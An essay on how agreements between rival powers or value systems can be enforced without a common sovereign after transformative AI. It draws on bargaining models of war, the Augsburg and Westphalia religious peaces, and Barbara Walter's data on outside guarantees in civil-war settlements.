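# Enforcing Agreements Among Rival Value Systems Without a Common Sovereign After Transformative AI

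## What enforcement does in a settlement between rival value systems

A settlement between rival value systems is an agreement by which groups with opposed moral, religious or political aims divide power, territory or resources and stop fighting over them. A value system here is the set of aims that a community, state or AI system has for the future. Two churches might settle by dividing a kingdom's parishes between them, and two former armies might settle by writing a constitution that gives each a fixed share of the cabinet.

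Most agreements hold partly because the parties live under a common sovereign, an authority that can compel each of them. When a tenant stops paying rent, a court can order payment and officers can collect it. Warring religious and ethnic communities have often had something comparable when an emperor, a dominant power or an outside state guaranteed the terms of their settlement. The largest states have no such authority above them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning only that no authority can police agreements between states.

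The problem is pressing for people who study transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, gives one version of it in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The United States and China agree to share the resources of the future before either knows which of them AI will put ahead. Some years later one of them has pulled ahead, and the question is why it should still hand over half.

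### Four jobs

A sovereign does more than punish people who break agreements. Someone has to observe what the parties do, judge whether a given act breaks the terms, and punish breaches so that a party loses more than it gains by defecting (breaking the terms to gain at the other side's expense). Someone also has to protect the weaker side in the meantime, because a penalty that arrives after an army has overrun a country does nothing for that country.

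If two powers agree to limit the AI systems they build, each will find it hard to observe whether the other complies. Oscar Delaney's forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can show roughly how large a data center is but not which algorithms run inside it. The powers also need a shared way to judge whether something breaks the terms, such as a new facility that one of them describes as medical research. Without it, a power that punishes what it honestly believes is a breach will look to its rival like the one that broke the agreement. Parties most need protection when they give up their means of defense. The political scientist Barbara Walter found that civil-war settlements tend to fail at that stage, disarmament, unless an outsider guards the parties.

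The possible substitutes for a sovereign differ in which of these jobs they can do. Mutual deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate with harm that outweighs the gain, provides punishment but leaves each side to do its own observing and judging. An arbiter without soldiers can do little besides judge. Shared institutions mostly help with observing and, if they split command of the army, with protection. An AI system with its own weapons might in principle do all four jobs, so the parties would have the most to fear from a fault in it.

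### The commitment problem

Rivals need enforcement even though peace is usually better for both of them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives a simple illustration of why peace is better. Two states are dividing $100. Either can instead go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each side between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting. The cost of war creates this range of peaceful bargains, and a more destructive war makes the range wider.

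Moral and religious disputes may not divide like money. Fearon names abortion as an issue that may not admit compromise, though he doubts that many disputes between states are of this kind, since the parties can usually add payments or link one issue to another. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argues that even indivisible issues leave room for a better bargain than war. If a holy city can only go to one side, a war over it is in effect a lottery that destroys part of the prize, and the two sides could draw lots at the same odds and destroy nothing. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. A state that loses the draw can still send its army, so, as with divisible issues, nothing holds the parties to the better bargain.

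Political scientists call it a commitment problem when parties prefer a deal to fighting but cannot trust each other to keep it once circumstances change. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have an open gunfight. Both understand the situation correctly, yet neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone.

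The most important case for AI is a shifting balance of power. Suppose one side is weak today and expects to be strong later. To prevent an attack now, it has to offer the stronger side at least as much as that side could win by fighting. If that amount is large, some of it has to be delivered in future years. But once the weak side has grown strong, it can refuse to deliver the rest. The stronger side can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

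Powell calculates how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. If war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and one side's chance of winning is about to rise by *Δ*, then patient parties will fight when *Δ*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, they will fight when the shift is more than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. Powell shows that the same condition, a change in power larger than the total gain from peace, also accounts for wars that start because striking first gives an advantage, and for wars over territory that is itself a source of strength.

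In Fearon's model, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and it need not expect an attack. His example is 1914, when Austrian and German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise was hardly worth proposing because Austria could have done little if a stronger Russia broke it. Fearon thinks this problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself. The fear is natural for a religious or ideological minority, since peace on the other side's terms may bring schools, laws and public life that its members regard as a moral disaster.

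Other wars can happen because each side hides its strength or exaggerates its resolve to get better terms, and the two then fail to find the bargain that exists. Better observation helps with this problem but does much less for a commitment problem. Powell thinks many long wars must involve a commitment problem, because after a few years of fighting the two sides know each other well. He cites a count of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years. He also doubts that ignorance explains the war of 1939, because British leaders became more willing to fight as they grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

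### A worked example

Forethought gives a numerical example for the United States and China. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overcome all rivals together. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000. Suppose each party values the logarithm of its holdings, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. In base ten, the winner's holdings are then worth 4, the loser's 0, and an equal share about 3.70.

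For a party with a chance *p* of seizing everything, the gamble is therefore worth 4*p* and the deal is worth 3.70, so the gamble is better only if *p* is above 3.70 ÷ 4, or about 0.92. At even odds, the gamble is worth the same to that party as a guaranteed 100 units, a fiftieth of what the deal provides. Forethought uses this comparison to work out who would sign an even split. It also applies to a party that signed long ago and is deciding whether to keep complying, with *p* as its chance of success if it breaks the terms today.

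The answer changes a great deal if the party values every unit equally. Its gamble is then worth 10,000*p* + (1 − *p*), which exceeds 5,000 when *p* is above 4,999 ÷ 9,999, or just under 0.5. The table shows the guaranteed holding that each kind of party would find as good as the gamble, for several values of *p*. A party breaks the deal when that holding is above 5,000.

| Chance of seizing everything | Party that values the logarithm | Party that values each unit equally |
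|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | about 2,500 |
| 50% | 100 | just over 5,000 |
| 75% | 1,000 | about 7,500 |
| 90% | about 3,980 | about 9,000 |
| 95% | about 6,310 | about 9,500 |

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to expect some moral and religious communities to be parties of the second kind. Spending on one's own comfort brings quickly diminishing returns, while spending on doing good in the world brings returns that diminish slowly or not at all. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is the clearest case, because under it ten thousand equally happy lives are worth exactly twice as much as five thousand. A church that counts saved souls might reason the same way. As people become very rich, they satisfy their wants for comfort and spend the rest of their resources on wants that do not run out.

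This tendency has plenty of exceptions. Forethought notes that selfish wants can be open-ended too (someone might like to own galaxies as collector's items) and that some moral outlooks are easy to satisfy. A community content with a good life for everyone in the Milky Way could leave all the other galaxies to total utilitarians, and both would get nearly everything they care about. The hard case is two communities that both want as much as possible and want it used in incompatible ways, such as worshippers of rival gods. A movement that regards half the world as hardly better than none of it may be even harder to settle with, because it would gamble for the whole world at worse than even odds.

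The amount of enforcement a deal needs also depends on the damage a fight would do, which the example leaves out. If the attempt to seize everything destroys a fifth of the prize, so that the winner gets 8,000 units, the party that values each unit equally keeps the deal until its chance of success passes about 0.62, and the party that values the logarithm keeps it until about 0.95. At a 90% chance of success, the party that values the logarithm still keeps the deal with no penalty, while the party that values each unit equally keeps it only if the penalty for a breach would take about 44% of the winnings. These figures assume that neither party cares about keeping a promise for its own sake. Many moral and religious traditions condemn oath-breaking, which would raise both thresholds, though their members have also found grounds for breaking promises to heretics and enemies.

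### Why AI makes the problem harder

States keep many agreements without a sovereign, partly because a state with a record of broken treaties loses trade, allies and trust. Forethought doubts that this would be enough after transformative AI. Great powers have no stronger body to appeal to, and a state has little reason to protect its reputation if it expects that breaking the agreement will leave no one able to punish it. The group suggests several alternatives, including balanced growth and AI systems built to enforce the terms even against their own makers, but regards all of them as untested.

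Timing makes the problem worse. In Forethought's example, the deal is most valuable when the odds are even. The two sides together would then give up as much as 9,800 of the 10,000 units to secure it, compared with 879 once one side has a 99% chance of winning. This is an argument for signing early, while both are uncertain, but the uncertainty that makes the deal attractive ends after they sign. A few years after two parties with logarithmic utility sign at 50%, one of them may have a 95% chance of winning, which is above even the higher threshold.

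A commitment is credible if the other side believes that its maker will uphold it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, identifies two reasons why AI makes credibility hard to achieve. Penalties that look heavy today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. A party's aims can also change, either because new leaders take over or because gaining power changes the current ones. A settlement between value systems is especially vulnerable to such changes, since the people who inherit it may hold a stricter version of the creed than the people who signed it.

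A settlement that forbids attack but doesn't address growth could fail while both parties obey its terms. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how AI could make growth feed on itself, with more output buying more machine labor, which produces more output. A country or trading bloc that began with over half of world output could then leave everyone else behind without attacking anyone or violating any international norm. Forethought's main doubt is that technology spreads, and it thinks the leader would have to make a determined effort to stop others from copying its technology.

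Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept. They add that doubt can help, since a rival that is unsure whether the leader could or would overrun it needs less reassurance to stay at peace. But doubt can also make the deal less stable, because each party acts on its own estimate of *p*. A party that wrongly believes it has a 95% chance of taking everything has as much reason to break the deal as one that is right.

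## How emperors and outside powers enforced religious peace in the Holy Roman Empire

The Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred princes, bishops and self-governing cities in central Europe, left a long record of settlement between rival faiths. After Martin Luther's followers broke with Rome in the 1520s, its rulers divided into Catholics and Protestants, and from 1555 they lived under two successive religious peaces. The emperor and his courts upheld the first, the Peace of Augsburg, which lasted until the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. The second, the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, made all its parties, including France and Sweden, responsible for upholding its terms. The two peaces can be compared because the dispute and most of the parties stayed the same, although the enforcers were not the only thing that changed.

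The emperor, who was always a Catholic, was the nearest thing these rulers had to a common sovereign, but he was weak. Seven princes, the electors, chose him. He shared lawmaking and taxation with the Diet, the assembly of the Empire's rulers, and he usually had to ask some of those rulers for troops to enforce a judgment.

### Augsburg, 1555

Emperor Charles V refused to take responsibility for a peace that tolerated Lutherans, so his brother Ferdinand negotiated it after wars in 1546–47 and 1552. *The Religious Peace of Augsburg*, as printed by German History in Documents and Images, barred the emperor and the princes from making war on one another over religion. Each prince could decide whether his territory would be Catholic or Lutheran, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. Lutheran rulers kept the church lands they had taken before 1552, and Ferdinand ordered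 the Empire's highest court not to hear suits about them. The peace did not cover Calvinists, the other main branch of Protestants. The parties meant the peace to last until the churches reunited, but they agreed that it would stay in force if they never did.

The Catholics and Protestants negotiating the 1555 Peace of Augsburg could not agree about bishops. Many German bishops ruled territories of their own, so a bishop who turned Lutheran might take his territory out of Catholic control. Ferdinand decreed that a bishop who changed his religion had to give up his office and its lands. To balance this, he declared separately that Protestant nobles and townspeople living under Catholic bishops could keep their worship. Protestant rulers never formally recognized the first rule and Catholics never recognized the second, according to the encyclopedia article *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*.

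Two companion laws provided the enforcement. One restored the Imperial Chamber Court, founded in 1495, whose judges were appointed by both the emperor and the princes. Sarah Ludin's *The Reformation Suits* (2019) describes it as the first court for the whole Empire that aspired to independence from the emperor's personal justice. The other law reformed the Circles, regional groups of states whose tasks included carrying out judgments. The Imperial Aulic Council was a second high court, under the emperor's control. Rulers who broke the peace risked the ban of the Empire, a form of outlawry that exposed their lands to seizure.

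### The judge as a party

The rule about bishops faced its hardest test in the 1580s, when the archbishop of Cologne became a Protestant, married, and tried to keep his state. Cologne was one of the seven electorates, and holding it would have given Protestants four of the seven votes that chose the emperor. The emperor ordered the Circles to support Cologne's Catholic clergy, but none did. Instead, Spanish and Bavarian troops, whose rulers stood to gain, enforced the Catholic interpretation of the rule, and a Bavarian prince became archbishop.

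The courts broke down in a dispute over who could sit on the commission that reviewed appeals from the Chamber Court. Princes served on the commission in rotation, and in 1588 it was the turn of the Protestant who governed the archbishopric of Magdeburg. Emperor Rudolf II refused to seat him because that would have meant accepting that a Protestant could hold a Catholic bishop's lands. The commission stopped working, so a ruler who lost a case could keep the judgment from taking effect by appealing.

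The Diet tried to get around the blockage by handing the appeals to another committee. In 1600 that committee took up four judgments ordering rulers to return four convents they had seized. The rulers argued that the peace did not cover convents of this kind. The Elector Palatine, who was the leading Calvinist prince, and his allies objected that only the full Diet could decide a point in dispute between Catholics and Protestants. A year later they agreed to block further inspections of the Chamber Court and to resist any judgment of the Aulic Council.

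Both sides had good reasons for what they did. Protestants were right to suspect that Catholics hoped to recover through the courts everything they had lost since 1552, and Maximilian of Bavaria, the most capable Catholic prince, was right to warn that the Protestant alternative would lead to anarchy. Ludin traces the trouble to the lawsuits of the Reformation, in which Catholic and Protestant lawyers had developed separate ways of reading the same law. By 1600 a judge could hardly rule on church property without adopting one side's reading.

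The case of Donauwörth, a small self-governing city in southern Germany, showed Protestants how the peace might then be enforced. The peace required the city to preserve both religions because both had existed there in 1555, but fewer than twenty Catholic households remained. The monks of a local abbey revived their public processions and began to carry banners. When the Protestant council interfered, the bishop of Augsburg obtained an order against it from the Aulic Council. In 1606 a crowd attacked the procession. Emperor Rudolf placed the city under the imperial ban and chose Duke Maximilian of Bavaria to enforce it, although Bavaria lay outside the imperial Circle to which Donauwörth belonged. Maximilian's army took the city in 1607. The citizens could not pay his costs, so he kept it.

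The monks had a real grievance, and the city had defied a court. But Protestant rulers saw a Catholic emperor send a Catholic duke to punish a Protestant city, which the duke then annexed. When the Diet met in 1608, the two sides could not agree, and several Protestant princes formed a military alliance, the Union. Catholic princes responded the next year by forming the League under Maximilian.

War began in Bohemia in 1618, and by 1629 Emperor Ferdinand II was winning it. That year he issued the Edict of Restitution, which ordered Protestants to return the church lands they had taken since 1552. Formally, the edict only applied the Catholic reading of the 1555 terms. But Ferdinand decided the disputed question without the Diet, when his armies could impose his answer. Sweden invaded the following year and presented itself as the protector of German Protestants. The imperial promise of 1555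 had held while emperors were too weak to reinterpret it, as Powell's model of shifting power would predict.

### Westphalia, 1648

The war ended with two treaties, both dated 24 October 1648. The emperor made one with Sweden, negotiated at Osnabrück, and the other with France, negotiated at Münster. The religious terms are in the Osnabrück treaty, of which German History in Documents and Images publishes long excerpts. Whoever had held a church, a monastery or a right of public worship on 1 January 1624 was to hold it from then on. This rule replaced a quarrel over who was entitled to a church with a factual question that people could settle using witnesses and records. Because the date fell before the Edict of Restitution, the rule also undid the emperor's gains of 1629. Subjects who had no right of worship in 1624 could pray at home, but their ruler could still order them to leave. The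 treaty also gave Calvinists the same legal standing as Lutherans.

The negotiators also addressed the problem of a partial judge. They required equal numbers of Catholics and Protestants on the Empire's high courts, and the historian Patrick Milton argues in *Guarantee and Intervention* (2019) that this made the courts more legitimate when they intervened against a ruler. In the Diet, the two groups were to settle religious questions by agreement, so neither could outvote the other. The pope protested against the treaties, but they had voided in advance any protest by churchmen or laymen.

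Two articles near the end of the Münster treaty, titled *Treaty of Westphalia* in an old English translation, set out the guarantee. All parties had to defend every article against anyone, "without distinction of Religion", so Catholic France had to protect Lutherans and Lutheran Sweden had to protect Catholics. An injured party first had to urge the offender to avoid force and submit the dispute to friendly settlement or the ordinary courts. If that produced no result within three years, the injured party could tell the other signatories that these means had failed, and all of them then had to help it "with Counsel and Force". No ruler within the Empire was allowed to pursue a claim by arms on his own.

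The last step of the procedure was weak because each guarantor judged for itself whether to believe the injured party's claim that talks and courts had failed, and the articles set no penalty for a guarantor that did nothing. The three-year wait was also long for a congregation that had lost its church, and far too long for a small state facing an army. The guarantee could therefore do more to deter the gradual loss of rights than to stop a sudden attack.

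The emperor's position changed more than anyone else's. According to Milton, the guarantee gave foreign powers a treaty right to intervene inside another state to protect its constitution and its subjects' religious rights, which no earlier treaty had done. Heinhard Steiger argues in *Concrete Peace and General Order* (1998) that the treaties were both international agreements and part of the Empire's constitution, so the emperor and the Diet could no longer change that constitution by themselves. An emperor who tried to repeat the edict of 1629 would break a treaty with two of the strongest military powers in Europe.

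### Guarantors with aims of their own

France and Sweden had fought for German liberties but also for land and influence, which the treaties gave them. Sweden received western Pomerania, the port of Wismar, and the church lands of Bremen and Verden, together with a seat in the Diet. Seven of the Circles had to raise five million thalers before the Swedish armies would leave. France gained Metz, Toul, Verdun and the Habsburg family's rights in Alsace, and it could keep a garrison at Philippsburg on the Rhine, with free passage for its troops. Steiger notes that the Swedish queen held her German lands as a vassal and was bound by imperial law in the Empire's internal disputes, while the French king took at least part of his gains in full sovereignty.

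German rulers soon began to use the guarantee against each other. In the 1660s Karl Ludwig, the Elector Palatine, was in dispute with the archbishop of Mainz over old legal claims, and the emperor sided with the archbishop. Liberty Fund's *Pufendorf's History of the German Empire* recounts that Karl Ludwig turned to France and Sweden as guarantors while the Ottomans were also seriously threatening the Empire. The guarantee thus let a weaker prince seek help when his overlord opposed him, but it also drew France and Sweden into a quarrel between two German neighbors.

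Louis XIV of France broke the treaty he was supposed to guarantee. It required him to preserve the liberty that the city of Strasbourg had enjoyed, but the same article also reserved the "Sovereign Dominion" he had acquired in Alsace. French courts read that reservation broadly, and in 1681 his army occupied the city. When France made peace at Ryswick in 1697, it helped write a clause that kept Catholic worship in many places it had occupied and was now returning, whatever the position there had been in 1624. This was an exception to the central rule of the settlement, and Protestants complained about it for decades.

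The guarantee outlived these breaches. Milton points out that the powers reaffirmed the Westphalian order as the basis of their relations in the treaties of Nijmegen (1679), Ryswick (1697), Rastatt and Baden (1714) and Teschen (1779). The first three settlements followed wars between the Empire and France, itself a guarantor. The order was suspended during those wars and worked between them.

Sweden's record is just as mixed. In 1707 Charles XII of Sweden had an army in Saxony, close to the emperor's lands, and used it to press for the rights of Protestants in Silesia, a Habsburg province. The emperor returned more than a hundred churches to them. This was probably the guarantee's clearest success on behalf of a religious minority, and it depended on an army that had come to Saxony for a different war. Sweden lost that war and most of its German territory. Half a century later it joined France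 and the Catholic emperor against Prussia, the strongest Protestant state in Germany, and cited its duty as guarantor. Prussia had broken the peace by invading Saxony in 1756, but Sweden also wanted to recover the part of Pomerania it had lost.

Christopher Close (2024), reviewing Milton's book on intervention in central Europe, calls the guarantee a "ready-made excuse" for outside powers to enter the Empire. He also accepts Milton's argument that it helped to establish minority rights under international protection. The Swedish case fits both judgments, since the king, who needed an excuse, relied on the same clause as the Silesians, who got their churches back. *The Mutual Guarantee of the Peace of Westphalia* (Milton 2020) treats the content of the guarantee as changing with diplomacy and the distribution of power.

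### The crisis of 1719

The most serious religious dispute of the following century began in the Palatinate, where a Catholic elector, Karl Philipp, ruled many Calvinists from his capital at Heidelberg. In 1719 he banned the Heidelberg Catechism, the Calvinists' standard statement of belief, because it described the Catholic Mass as idolatry. He also took over the nave of the city's main church, which the Calvinists had used while Catholics worshipped on the other side of a dividing wall. The Calvinist church council appealed to Protestant princes elsewhere in Germany.

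By then Sweden was in no condition to help. The Protestant rulers acted through their own body at the Diet, the Corpus Evangelicorum, which passed resolutions, collected grievances and wrote to the emperor. George I, who was both king of Great Britain and ruler of Hanover, sent an envoy to Heidelberg. Milton's *The Early Eighteenth-Century German Confessional Crisis* (2016) follows the dispute through these legal and diplomatic channels. The Protestant princes also acted outside them. By late November 1719 the king of Prussia had closed the Catholic church at Minden, in his own territory, and George I had closed the one at Celle in Hanover.

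Reprisals worked by giving Catholics elsewhere a reason to pressure the elector, but they were hard to reconcile with the peace the princes said they were defending. The Peace of Westphalia prescribed talks and lawsuits for up to three years, and Prussia acted within months. The Catholics of Minden had done nothing to the Calvinists of Heidelberg, and if their worship went back to 1624, the same treaty protected it. Prussia and Hanover could answer that they were guarantors of the peace, since the German princes had joined in the mutual guarantee. On that view, each prince could judge a breach for himself and choose his own penalty.

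Emperor Charles VI thought his authority as a judge was at stake, because if Prussia could punish Catholics in Minden for an offense in Heidelberg, the courts would bind only rulers too weak to ignore them. He put pressure on both sides, and in 1720 Elector Karl Philipp gave back the nave of the church, then moved his capital to Mannheim in annoyance. It is hard to say whether the emperor's orders or the closed churches influenced the elector more. They probably reinforced each other, because the orders let him present his retreat as obedience, and the reprisals gave the emperor an urgent reason to act.

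An earlier dispute suggests that timing mattered too. From 1707 the Protestants of Nassau-Siegen, a small territory with a Catholic prince, brought similar complaints to the Corpus Evangelicorum, which responded with resolutions and letters. Milton thinks the response was milder partly because the Empire was then at war with France, the Catholic guarantor, and openly opposing the emperor might have looked disloyal.

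### What kept the peace

By most accounts the settlement succeeded. Steiger credits it with preserving internal peace for almost a century, and the historian A. W. Ward, in the *Cambridge Modern History*, thought that the foundations laid in 1648 mostly lasted for nearly a century and a half. It is hard to tell how much the guarantee contributed, because the parties changed several things at once.

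War-weariness explains much of the peace of 1648, which Ward describes as one the nations could no longer bear to see delayed. But hardly anyone who had fought in the Thirty Years' War was still alive in 1719, when rulers with large armies again quarreled over churches and again stopped short of fighting. Something other than fresh memories of the war must have held them back.

The balance of power is harder to separate from the guarantee. The treaties never mention it (Oxford University Press, 2014), and Steiger dates its arrival as a principle of European order to the settlements of 1713–14. Even so, France cared who governed the Palatinate because of its rivalry with the Habsburgs, and it would have opposed a too-powerful emperor without any treaty. The treaty added a list of rights whose violation would justify intervention, and a lawful way for a threatened prince to ask for it.

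Better rules also deserve part of the credit for the peace after 1648. Augsburg lasted 63 years without a foreign guarantor, and it failed largely over questions it had left open. The fixed date of 1624 settled the most dangerous of these, and the inclusion of the Calvinists settled another. The Peace of Prague, which the emperor made with Saxony in 1635, comes closest to a test of new terms without foreign guarantors. Nearly all the Protestant governments accepted it, yet the war went on for another thirteen years. But the comparison is weak, because that peace gave the Calvinists no rights and France and Sweden were still fighting to improve their own position.

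The emperor's courts did most of the routine enforcement after 1648. Close notes that they intervened most often in the smaller territories, usually by sending a commission to change how a place was governed and rarely by force. The Aulic Council even suspended a duke of Mecklenburg-Schwerin from power, partly because he had disregarded agreements his predecessors had made with their subjects. Such cases could take years, with uncertain results, and nobody could have treated the king of Prussia this way.

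France and Sweden provided a check on the emperor himself, which the courts could not do. In exchange, the Empire gave up territory, money and some control over its own laws. Ordinary people also suffered, because rulers could still expel subjects whose religion had no standing in their territory in 1624, as the archbishop of Salzburg did to his Protestants in the 1730s. Milton notes that such expulsions were legal under the treaty, though they caused outrage across Europe. Friedrich Karl von Moser, a jurist who campaigned against despotic princes, wrote in 1761 that the peace was the foundation of the princes' greatness and of their subjects' misfortune.

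France's motives made its guarantee both strong and dangerous. Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, when he revoked the Edict of Nantes, but he remained a guarantor of it in Germany. German Protestants could rely on his wish to keep the emperor weak, whether or not he sympathized with their religion, and the emperor had to take that wish into account. The same ambition drew Louis toward Strasbourg and the Rhine, where the treaty limited his expansion. When he broke the treaty there, no outside court or guarantor was strong enough to restrain him, and Catholic and Protestant princes fought France alongside the emperor.

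## What civil-war data show about outside guarantees

The Westphalian guarantee is a single case, but there have been enough civil wars in the last eighty years to compare. Civil wars also resemble conflicts among rival value systems more than most wars between states do, because the enemies usually have to go on living in one country, often with opposed religions or ideologies.

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) reports that 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation between 1940 and 1990, but only 20% of civil wars did. The enemies held serious talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars that ended in those years, and in all but one of the 17 they drafted at least a ceasefire. Walter concluded that civil-war enemies could often agree on terms but could not trust each other to carry them out. Many scholars had instead thought that the enemies hated each other too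 much to compromise or were fighting over things they could not divide.

### Forty-one wars

Walter included a war only if it caused at least a thousand battle deaths a year, the national government was a main combatant, and both sides resisted effectively. A settlement counted as successful if the enemies had bargained over it together, it left the opposition intact as an organized party, and the war did not restart for at least five years. When a treaty collapsed sooner, Walter counted it as a failure and classed the war by who eventually won. This happened in Greece, China, Jordan, Laos, Vietnam, Chad and Uganda, where the treaties all broke down within a year.

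Walter defined a third-party guarantee as any promise by an outside power, spoken or implied, to protect the parties while they carried out the treaty, and sorted guarantees by strength. A weak guarantee was only a formal promise that a leader or a leader's envoy made publicly during the talks. A moderate one required at least 500 soldiers in the country before the parties began to carry out the terms, and a strong one at least 10,000.

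All six civil wars with an outside guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. This comparison exaggerates the difference because in most of the 35 the enemies never negotiated, so an outsider had nothing to guarantee. The gap is still large among the 17 wars with talks, where all six with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement and only two of the eleven without one did. If outsiders had assigned the six guarantees at random among those 17 wars, all six would have gone to wars with successful settlements about once in 440 tries.

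Other factors predicted success much less well than outside guarantees. Enemies were more likely to negotiate if their war had been long and deadly, but once talks had begun, the war's length and death toll no longer predicted success. A military stalemate did, though less strongly than a guarantee. Mediators were present at only half of the successful settlements. Walter thinks they owe their reputation largely to the guarantees they often bring from their own governments.

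The results on identity are the most relevant to rival value systems. Three of the 12 wars in which ethnicity was central ended in a settlement, compared with five of the other 29. Walter found only a weak sign that religious wars were harder to settle. Twelve wars are too few to prove that identity makes no difference, but enemies in Sudan, Lebanon and Zimbabwe agreed to terms across religious, tribal or racial lines.

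### The danger after signing

Two states that make peace can withdraw behind their borders and keep their armies. They can watch each other, build defenses, find allies and set up buffer zones. If one attacks anyway, the other can fight about as well as it could before the treaty. Two sides that make peace in a civil war have to become one country with one army. Each must give up its territory and disband its soldiers while no neutral police force or trusted court exists to protect it. After that, it can neither punish a breach nor survive an attack.

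By disarming as the treaty requires, the parties therefore create the kind of shift in power that Powell's model describes. Suppose two armies are evenly matched and one disarms first, raising the other's chance of winning from a half to near certainty. By Powell's formula, if the side due to disarm first is patient, it would rather keep fighting unless war would destroy at least a third of what is at stake.

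Walter doubts that it is enough for the two sides to disarm in small steps, with each moving only after the other has. However slow the schedule, both armies are gone at the end, and a side that intends to cheat can wait until then. A plan that is 95% safe may not look good to people who expect to die if it fails. The new government and police do little to reassure them, since former fighters with old loyalties run both and nobody has yet seen them act fairly.

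During the talks that ended white minority rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the white leader, Ian Smith, called control of the army and police during the transition a make-or-break issue. Robert Mugabe, who led the guerrillas, said he would rather control the army and give Smith every seat in parliament than the reverse. In Nigeria, the government offered the rebel Ibos an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and a mostly Ibo police force in their own areas. The Ibos feared a massacre without an outsider to protect them, and fought on until they lost.

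An outside power can break the deadlock by guarding both sides until a new army and government are in place. Walter argues that its promise is credible only if it has its own stake in the outcome, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a way to show that it means to act, such as stationing troops at the camps where fighters assemble. The guarantor need not be neutral. Many people thought Britain favored the white Rhodesians, and this seems to have made the whites more willing to accept majority rule.

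The two wars that ended well without a guarantor were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. In Colombia, the national army had mostly stayed out of the fighting between the Conservative and Liberal parties, which relied on small bands of armed peasants. The royalists in Yemen had no regular army and had to bargain with tribal sheikhs for men before each large operation. In both countries, the parties made peace by buying the loyalty of the generals or the tribes. They had no large armies of their own to disband, so neither side had to become defenseless. The Colombian parties also agreed to divide offices equally and take turns in the presidency. Walter developed this explanation after identifying the two cases as exceptions, so the cases are consistent with the theory but do not test it independently.

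### Separate forces and merged forces

The strength of the guarantee made no difference to the outcome, since all six guaranteed settlements succeeded. But Walter noticed that the treaty that left the parties best able to protect themselves came with the weakest guarantee, and the treaties that gave them almost no protection came with the strongest.

| Settlement | Outside guarantee | What the parties kept or received |
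|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1972 | Weak: the Ethiopian emperor's promise | A southern regional government with its own revenue; equal numbers of northern and southern soldiers in the army's southern command |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | Moderate | Shares of political and military power |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | Moderate: 1,200 British and Commonwealth troops | For the whites, a fifth of the seats in the lower house and control of the air force; for the guerrillas, assembly camps far from Rhodesian bases |
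| Nicaragua, 1989 | Moderate: 800 Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers | For the Contra rebels, self-governing zones covering a fifth of the country; for the Sandinistas, command of the army after they lost the election |
| Lebanon, 1958 | Strong: about 14,000 US troops | Two seats each in a four-member cabinet |
| Lebanon, 1976 | Strong: about 30,000 Syrian troops | No political terms |

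In Sudan, the southern rebels delayed signing until Emperor Haile Selassie personally guaranteed their safety, though he sent no soldiers. They could accept such a weak guarantee because southern troops would remain in the south under a command that the north did not control alone. In Zimbabwe, the parties also had ways to escape. Many of the guerrillas' camps were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, and whites could keep British citizenship alongside their new one.

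Six cases can only suggest a pattern, and an outside power may send more troops where it finds more disorder. But the pattern fits another of Walter's findings, that demands for disarmament tended to frighten former enemies more than reassure them. Most assumed that the other side could hide weapons or buy new ones. They felt safer, and were more likely to carry out the treaty, when each side kept some weapons that the other could see.

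Only one of the seven separatist wars ended in a settlement, and that was in Sudan, where the south accepted self-government inside a single state. This is a problem for the argument that civil wars are hard to settle because the sides lose their separate armies, since partition would let each side keep its forces behind a new border. Walter's explanation is that a government that gives up territory looks weak to all its other rivals. Whether or not this is the reason, keeping separate forces can leave other obstacles to peace in place.

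### How much six cases can prove

Walter checked in two ways whether outsiders only guarantee settlements that would have succeeded anyway. She restricted the comparison to the 17 negotiated wars, and she read the history of individual negotiations. She reasoned that if guarantees were unnecessary, enemies would have signed and carried out a treaty as soon as they agreed on the main issues. In most cases they settled political and economic questions first and found security the hardest to resolve. Uganda's government and rebels agreed in December 1985 to share power and form a joint army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the force meant to monitor the ceasefire, and the parties never carried out the terms. In Chad, a unity government took office in 1979, but the African peacekeepers it expected did not arrive on schedule, and war resumed within months.

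These histories show that the parties wanted guarantors, but not why the guarantors stayed away. Britain and Canada may have refused because they thought the Ugandan deal was doomed.

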